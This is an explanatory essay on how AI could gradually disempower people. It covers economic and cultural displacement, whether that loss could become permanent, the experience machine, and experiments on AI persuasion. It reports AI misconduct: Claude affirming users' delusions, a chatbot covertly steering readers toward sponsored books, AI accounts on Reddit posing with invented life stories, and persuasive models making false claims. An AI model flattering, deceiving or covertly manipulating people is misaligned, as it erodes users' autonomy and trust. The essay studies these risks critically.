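Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, so they have to keep them fed, educated and fairly willing. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human workers.

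In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, a share that has barely moved in over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, most people no longer get money from wages, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. A company that kept humans in charge would probably lose to one that didn't.

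Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Suppose half the population stops work in protest. The protest costs the government 45% of its revenue if human work and spending supply 90% of that revenue, but only 5% if they supply 10%. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on the protesters, which an obedient machine would not do.

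Each loss makes the next one harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and the laws they win bring further profits. The state could tax AI and share out the money, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since the economy would serve people only as long as the government did.

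People might end up richer than today but with little say in what the economy is for. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect engaging virtual worlds full of AI characters to be cheap, along with drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. These are close to the two forms of the Matrix-style scenario, simulated captivity and sedation, except that people would choose them.

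### From making culture to consuming it

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, songs and beliefs spread by copying, some because they help the people who adopt them and others because they exploit human weaknesses, as parasites do. Both kinds have always needed people to keep them going, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a belief could become.

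AI could remove that limit, because it can itself write, select and pass on cultural material. An ideology might then keep spreading among machines while it ruined the people who believed it. AI could also speed up the process, testing many versions of a conspiracy theory in the time people need to learn to distrust one.

Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in unrelated models. Sydney is a weak example of culture that no longer needs human hosts, because it did little harm and much of it was spread by people who found it fascinating. But it shows that a pattern can pass from one company's model to another's without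 anyone intending it.

The slide into passivity would start with AI supplying what people rarely get from each other, such as something close to unlimited patience at any hour. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it would miss more of what others are doing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. Human artists would also adapt their work to AI audiences, as many now adapt it to recommendation algorithms.

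Human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, have better tools and wider audiences than their predecessors, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In the extreme case, AI-made content becomes so compelling that it reliably overrides people's judgment, turning them into "passive consumers of culture" who no longer help to create it.

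This last step has the least support. It assumes that AI will find a stimulus much stronger than any that social media companies have found in years of trying. People also already consume culture that others made, and most people who enjoy music have never written a song. The larger change would be that no human had made the culture and that audiences could no longer make unpopular work fail.

### Whether people would let it happen

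A society that noticed all this might resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He asks for the missing social mechanisms, the recurring processes by which people interpret a technology, organize around it and change its course.

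One of these is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Predictions can also defeat themselves. For example, a widespread fear that AI will take control might produce a movement strong enough to prevent it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", meaning one caused more by the expectation of a technology than by the technology itself.

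His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back, a response they call reactance. But people who love a chatbot, or whose jobs depend on AI companies, might become what Jedlička calls "AI-loyalists" and defend AI against the radicals.

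He also doubts that the decline would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and different relations between companies and the state, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. That pressure is real, but countries have kept very different welfare systems and labor laws despite long economic competition.

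Jedlička makes a good case against a smooth decline, but an uneven decline can still end in disempowerment. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that disempowerment might proceed for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The argument about dependence also gives a reason to expect later resistance to be weaker. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance is most likely to succeed early, when the fewest people see a need for it.

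### When a loss becomes permanent

People can hand over decisions without losing the power to make them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to restore it. People don't have to supervise every machine to keep that influence, but they must be able, through some institution, to challenge important decisions and change what the machines are for.

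Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to keep present influence apart from the prospect of recovery. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people will keep their influence or eventually regain it, given that some hazardous process is under way:

probability of permanent loss = 1 − *Q*

A country under military occupation may have an *H* close to 0 but a high *Q*, if its allies are winning the war. A prosperous democracy whose last human grid engineers have retired might have a high *H* but a much lower *Q* than its citizens think. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so the distinction is useful mainly for avoiding the mistake of treating evidence that people have little influence now, or have had little for a long time, as proof that they can never recover it.

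Suppose a city lets AI run its food supply, and the people who used to do the job move on. The council can still vote to switch the system off, but if training new workers takes six months and the city has food for five days, the food would run out long before the workers were ready. To take back control, the city needs legal authority, people who know how to do the work, and enough reserves to last through the changeover. It could keep all three at some expense, for example by practicing without the AI twice a year.

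By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might lose influence better than they explain why people could never regain it. They argue that the loss would be permanent because the economy, culture and the state would fail together, so none could repair the others. That is plausible if machines also run the police and the army. But the loss would be hard to call permanent for humanity if even one large country kept the skills and institutions to run itself.

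### Nozick's experience machine

Being able to go back helps people only if they want to. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick asked whether they would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, and philosophers long treated the refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it.

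The tank is much like Neo's pod, but its occupant has chosen to enter it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns against using the film to judge Nozick's question, because viewers also object to the humans' enslavement. In Nozick's 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and anyone may use one.

Most people refuse the experience machine at first. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original question to 79 students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

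In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He told students that they were living in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Anyone who refuses to enter Nozick's machine because it isn't real should be eager to leave it, especially for the life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

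His groups were small, however, with about 24 students each according to Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the 13% as the result of the reversed question in general, but it comes from the prison version alone, and most people would rather stay in a pleasant simulation than wake up in prison, whatever they think of reality.

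Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% of students said the machine would be better for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris.

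| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine (Nozick's question) | 79 | 16% | Weijers (2013) |
| Stay in it, real life unknown | about 24 | 46% | De Brigard (2010) |
| Stay in it, real life in prison | 24 | 87% | De Brigard (2010) |
| Stay in it, real life rich in Monaco | about 24 | 50% | De Brigard (2010) |
| For Boris, machine more pleasant | about 80 | 55% | Weijers (2013) |
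| For Boris, both equally pleasant | 81 | 10% | Rowland |
| Enter the machine (reworded) | 140 | 42% | Weijers (2019) |
| The same, with family and friends in machines of their own | 101 | 68% | Weijers (2019) |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely dismisses Rowland's result because he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems too harsh, since Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Together, the experiments suggest that most people value reality but many would trade it for enough pleasure.

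Attachment to the present explains only part of the refusal to choose the machine. The share choosing it was roughly 40 percentage points higher for Weijers's question about Boris than for Nozick's question. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine works, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making the status quo neutral. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens attachment to the present, so this attachment may account for between 30% and 60% of the difference.

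Refusing to leave the machine may also be reasonable rather than a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who refuse are reasonably holding on to particular people and places. The 2019 experiment supports him. When participants learned that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, the share who would stay out fell from 58% to 32%. Participants would never meet these people again in either case, but the machine offered convincing copies.

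In a whole population, one person's refusal would therefore depend on other people's. Each person who plugs in gives their friends one less reason to stay out, a network effect of the kind Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI-made culture. Still, about a third of the participants would have stayed in reality even after losing everyone they loved, so a machine that relied on consent would need another way to deal with such people.

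People are also more willing to accept pleasure if it doesn't require a false world. In an experiment by Hindriks and Douven (2018), described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% said they would use the experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill that gave them pleasure and left their view of the world intact. By that measure, people would accept a contented and idle life more readily than a simulated one.

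The participants didn't have to give anything up when they gave these answers. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that reluctance to take risks may influence people's choices, and points to Second Life, an online world in which some users find meaning. But those users can log off whenever they like, so their choice is much less drastic than the one Nozick described.

### Agent Smith's failed paradise

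In The Matrix, Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells the captured Morpheus that the first Matrix was a perfect world where nobody suffered. Nobody would accept it, and the machines lost "entire crops" of people. Smith believes that human beings define their reality through misery and suffering, so the machines rebuilt the Matrix as the world of 1999.

The experiments give little evidence that people reject a life because it is too pleasant. When the machine offered Boris more pleasure than reality did, more people chose it for him. In the film, a rebel named Cypher makes a similar choice when he betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life in the Matrix with no memory of having left.

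Smith may have a better point about belief. Participants in the experiments judge the machine from outside, whereas his captives had to find their world convincing from within. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw makes a similar objection to Nozick. An ordinary person who suddenly rivals Proust as a novelist and has crowds of admirers would find this odd, so the machine would have to alter their mind a great deal to keep up the illusion. Someone born into paradise would have no ordinary life to compare it with and might notice nothing. A few setbacks would make the illusion easier to maintain, and Weijers included them in his machine, where people still strive for goals and feel grief.

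### What people hand over to chatbots

Surveys about imaginary tanks don't measure how people treat the assistants they already have. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

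They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they had another Claude model rate each relevant conversation for its potential to cause one of these problems, and checked samples of its ratings against human ratings.

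Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, though at 100 million conversations a day that would still be 76,000 daily. About one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort someone's actions, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had the potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software.

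In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them, and the users returned with more elaborate suspicions. In others, it wrote messages that users sent word for word to partners or relatives. Some regretted this at once, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

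In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many of them had noticed. People can only object to a distortion they are aware of, so their approval is a poor safeguard against this kind of passivity.

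The share of troubling conversations in the rated set also grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

Ordinary use looks less passive. Anthropic (2026) reports that Stanford researchers analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three quarters of them, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its work before using it. In more than half of all the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. How much they understood of the result varied.

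### Skills and attachments

People who delegate a task for long enough may become worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4%. The patients were different in the two periods and the doctors' workload may have changed, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

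A randomized trial gives cleaner evidence about learning. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. The experiment was short and small, and neither study tested whether practice would make up for what people had lost or failed to learn.

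Losing a skill doesn't always make people less free. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. They can go wherever they like, and more safely than before. They would be in trouble only if GPS failed and nobody on board remembered the old method. The U.S. Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks. It could do so because the books and some of the teachers were still available.

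People can find an attachment harder to give up than a tool. Sharma and colleagues examined 4,150 conversations with signs of moderate or severe attachment. Users in these conversations most often treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. Some kept files of anniversaries and shared history so the relationship could continue in the next conversation. Users with severe dependency asked for guidance on almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support had collapsed.

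OpenAI discovered how strong such attachments can be in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share was still hundreds of thousands of people. The protesters behaved much like Jedlička's loyalists, and like De Brigard's students they preferred what they already had to a replacement that was supposed to be better. But they were not passive, and their protests delayed the model's removal by six months.

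Most of the reliance researchers have measured looks reversible. A programmer can write the next function by hand, and a doctor can practice without the AI. Severe dependency is different, because people who cannot get through a day without a chatbot may be no freer to stop than an addict is. Researchers have found that such people are a small minority, but studies of single conversations can't show whether they recover.

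Kulveit and colleagues worry about reliance on AI by hospitals, companies and governments, which this evidence would hardly show. These institutions can become unable to work without AI even if each employee could work without it for an afternoon. Measuring their reliance would require switching the systems off for a while and seeing what still works.

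## How persuasive AI systems have proved in experiments

Harari thinks that software that is good enough with language could control people without touching them. Whether he is right depends partly on how much a conversation with an AI system can change a person. Researchers have now measured this in well over 100,000 conversations. AI has changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders have, but the researchers paid people to take part, and most of the change wore off within months.

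### How such an experiment works

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Participants read a statement, usually about a policy, and rate how far they agree with it from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns them to groups at random. One group has a typed conversation with an AI that has instructions to win them over. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated.
3. Everyone rates the same statement again.
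4. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, allowing for where people started.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 51. The AI's effect is then 11 percentage points. Without a control group it would look like 12, because people's answers drift a little even when nobody argues with them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had some conspiracy believers talk about firefighters, pets or American medicine instead, and their belief still fell by 1.4 points.

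An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely. In experiments on behavior, a percentage point usually means that one more person in a hundred signs or buys something, so a 12-point effect on a petition is not the same size as a 12-point effect on an opinion.

### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes and were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

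The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best of them won prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers were professionals who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

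| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters outperformed ordinary people by 3.6 points, less than AI's lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, in case a few were much more persuasive than average. The best human, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

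The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practice against the AI, see how well each of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. After eight hours with the tool, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but they were not detectably more persuasive, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

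Limiting the AI's speed and the length of its replies worked better. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were very good and had studied its methods. This explains the AI's lead but offers little protection, since nobody who wants to persuade people has a reason to limit the AI in this way.

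The rules may have somewhat exaggerated the AI systems' lead. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, though a campaigner at work could do both. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than any of them.

AI also did better than campaign advertisements in Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was 20.3 points higher than in the control group after a conversation with AI, and 13.5 points higher after a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the conversations typically lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never agree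 to such a conversation.

### From opinions to actions

To get money or labor from people, a machine must get them to act, whatever they think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this kind of persuasion by comparing AI with canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After each conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

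The threefold ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, a writer for the research organization Forethought, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. Canvassers also usually work face to face, and having to type removed any advantage they gain from meeting people in person.

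In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. They tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

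The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few data points, the true correlation could still be 0.5 in either experiment. But giving people facts about the issue, the strategy that changed opinions most, raised signing least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the AI combine all the strategies, including asking people to commit themselves or to plan when they would act.

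The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Getting sympathizers to sign is useful to a campaign, but it is very different from making people act against their own views. A large effect on opinions therefore does not guarantee that people will do what an AI system urges them to do.

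### Steering people who don't notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied choices that people had not yet made. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalog, on the understanding that they would receive it. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Each participant used a search engine or a chatbot, under one of five conditions.

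| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

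Ranking sponsored books higher in the search results had almost no effect, as people chose them at close to the 20% rate expected by chance. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot also had little effect. Telling the chatbot to persuade people greatly increased how often they chose sponsored books.

When the chatbot tried to persuade without being told to hide it, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, although most of those who did could name a promoted book. (The accuracy column counts everyone who noticed nothing as zero.) Telling the chatbot to hide the persuasion weakened the effect, but the chatbot still swayed far more people than the search engine did.

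The warning and the labels had surprisingly little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps people saw that a book was sponsored without realizing that the chatbot's praise for it was part of the sponsorship. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention a similar finding about labels that identify a message as written by AI, the kind of disclosure Harari proposes.

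The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of success were attaching doubts and warnings to the other books or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. It rarely made things up. The chatbot chose these tactics itself, so the experiment can't show for certain that they caused people's choices.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. About a third kept it, regardless of condition. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had been persuaded to choose a book valued it as much as anyone else. But about two thirds of participants preferred the dollar, so most did not care much about the choice. When participants learned about the sponsorship and could decide again, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions.

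This experiment comes closest to manipulation as defined earlier, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. The chatbot's enthusiasm for them was therefore no guide to which book would suit the reader, yet most readers took it as advice.

### Why a large number of facts persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues, to find out what makes AI persuasive. They published the results before the contests with debaters, and much of the later work builds on them.

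Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, a gain of about 3 to 3.6 percentage points. Tailoring the argument to a person's stated views, age or politics added only about 0.4 points. This weakens the common worry that AI will be irresistible because it knows us so well. But the experiment doesn't show that adapting to people is useless, because even an AI with no such data can respond to what someone says during the conversation.

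The researchers also gave the models different instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. It also worked better than telling the model to use stories, appeal to people's moral values or listen before arguing, although these techniques all have some support in psychology. Moral appeals and listening first did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. On average, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

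Later results from the contests with debaters fit this account. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed. When it was slowed to human speed, it made about 12 and lost its advantage. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

*Just the Facts* tested more directly what makes AI persuasive by removing possible causes one at a time. In the standard version, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it, and their belief fell by 10.9 points. When the AI had to persuade them without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate.

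But halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference either, although it cut the number of claims by about a third. The experiment could have missed a loss smaller than 6 or 7 points. Still, the result is better evidence that relevant facts matter than that more facts are always better. In a second experiment, a single written message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, which suggests that part of the advantage of talking is that a conversation has room for more content.

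Chen and colleagues, however, gave models the same instruction to provide facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped some models slightly but reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A fact-heavy style may therefore not be best for every model, and it was the worst of the eight styles for getting signatures.

Flattery doesn't seem to explain why AI systems are persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people discuss feminism aloud with an AI. Nearly every conversation included some flattery, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. Opinions also moved in a feminist direction when the AI had no instructions to argue for either side, so an AI can shift views without being asked to.

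### Argument or manipulation?

It is hard to call it manipulation when people change their minds because they have heard good evidence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) separates persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject. By that test, an AI that tells a believer in a conspiracy theory what the evidence shows is doing what a good teacher does. The AI worked just as well when the researchers told it to inform people rather than persuade them.

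However, inspecting the reasons takes time. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and participants were unlikely to look them all up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could not tell by instinct when a persuader was making things up. In the contests with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had made things up.

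*The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that whatever made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The fact-checking model rated 81% of the AI's claims accurate overall, but in the most persuasive combinations almost 30% were inaccurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when instructed to provide facts and 78% of the time otherwise.

The false claims AI models make when persuading people look more like a side effect of making so many claims than a necessary part of persuasion. Models that made more false claims also made more claims overall, and once the researchers accounted for the total, the false ones made the models no more persuasive. Telling one model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. One method of further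 training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

An AI that persuades people with factual claims can mislead them if the claims are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for it or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two was small enough to be chance, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while only 7% moved that far towards it.

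A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments sharply cut the increase in belief, to 4.6 points, and left the AI almost as good at arguing against the theories. A later correction also brought belief below its starting level. So whether a persuasive AI leaves people better or worse informed depends heavily on its developers and on whether anyone corrects it.

Under the accuracy instruction, only about 6% of the AI's checkable claims were clearly false, yet it still moved people 4.6 points towards theories that were nearly all false. It could do this by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion. Each fact would pass a fact-check, but the selection can still deceive, and this may be the hardest kind of manipulation to prevent.

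### How long the effects last

A month after the first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up after a longer interval, in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

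These figures suggest that AI's effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. An effect that lost 60% every month would fall to 1% of its original size after five months, but about 14% of AI's effect remained. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed.

Keeping people's opinions 13 points from where they would otherwise be would require talking to them repeatedly. This isn't far-fetched, since many people already talk to a chatbot every day. But nobody knows whether repeated conversations would increase the effect, only maintain it, or make people tired of the subject. This is the gap in the research that matters most to the idea of control through language.

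### What the participants were willing to do

The researchers paid participants to sit through a conversation. Outside an experiment, people can leave, and few want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with an AI. The topics were also favorable because the debaters had picked ones that were easy to argue. Linch thinks AI's visible influence in the world is much smaller than its laboratory results would suggest, and puts its overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

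Experiments may also understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers can't ethically let it use every tactic. Linch describes a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly had AI accounts argue with users of Reddit, an online forum. Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. The AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, whereas the same model had reached about the 78th in a more conventional test by OpenAI.

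Most of the actions in these experiments required little effort or money. Signing a petition takes a minute, the donations came from a £1 bonus, and the book was free. The political experiments also dealt mostly with policies rather than convictions central to people's lives.

There is some evidence on beliefs that matter more to people. In *Just the Facts*, people who called their conspiracy theory very important to their understanding of the world still lowered their belief ratings by 8 points on average. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgments that lasted at least 14 days. But in the standard version of the first *Just the Facts* experiment, only about one believer in six ended up thinking the theory was more likely false than true. None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade people to give up a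 religion or leave a marriage.

Nearly all the experiments also tested whether AI could persuade people to adopt a view or do something new. Keeping a population passive would require persuading people to stop doing things, such as voting, striking or running their own power stations. That might be easier, since doing nothing takes no effort, or much harder, since people would be giving up something they value.

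## Whether persuading individuals adds up to controlling a population

The experiments measured what a conversation does to a person who has agreed to have it. To control a whole population's beliefs this way, without pods or drugs, an AI system would have to meet four requirements:

- It reaches nearly everyone, including people who would rather not talk to it.
- It pushes them in a common direction.
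- The changes last, or the system keeps renewing them.
- People have no outside source by which they could find the error.

The experiments mainly provide evidence about how long changes last. The researchers recruited the participants, chose which side the AI would argue and left everyone free to look things up afterwards.

Persuasion could move people in the same direction without making them agree on politics. If people of every party came to think that voting and protesting were pointless, they would be about as passive as if they agreed on everything.

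### A sum for a whole population

Suppose that an AI system shifts the opinions of the people it talks to by 13 percentage points, that 40% of the shift remains after a month, and that the system reaches a tenth of the population. The average opinion in the whole population then moves by

13 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 percentage points

On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a move from 50 to about 50.5. A change of that size in votes could decide a very close election, but it is far from controlling a population.

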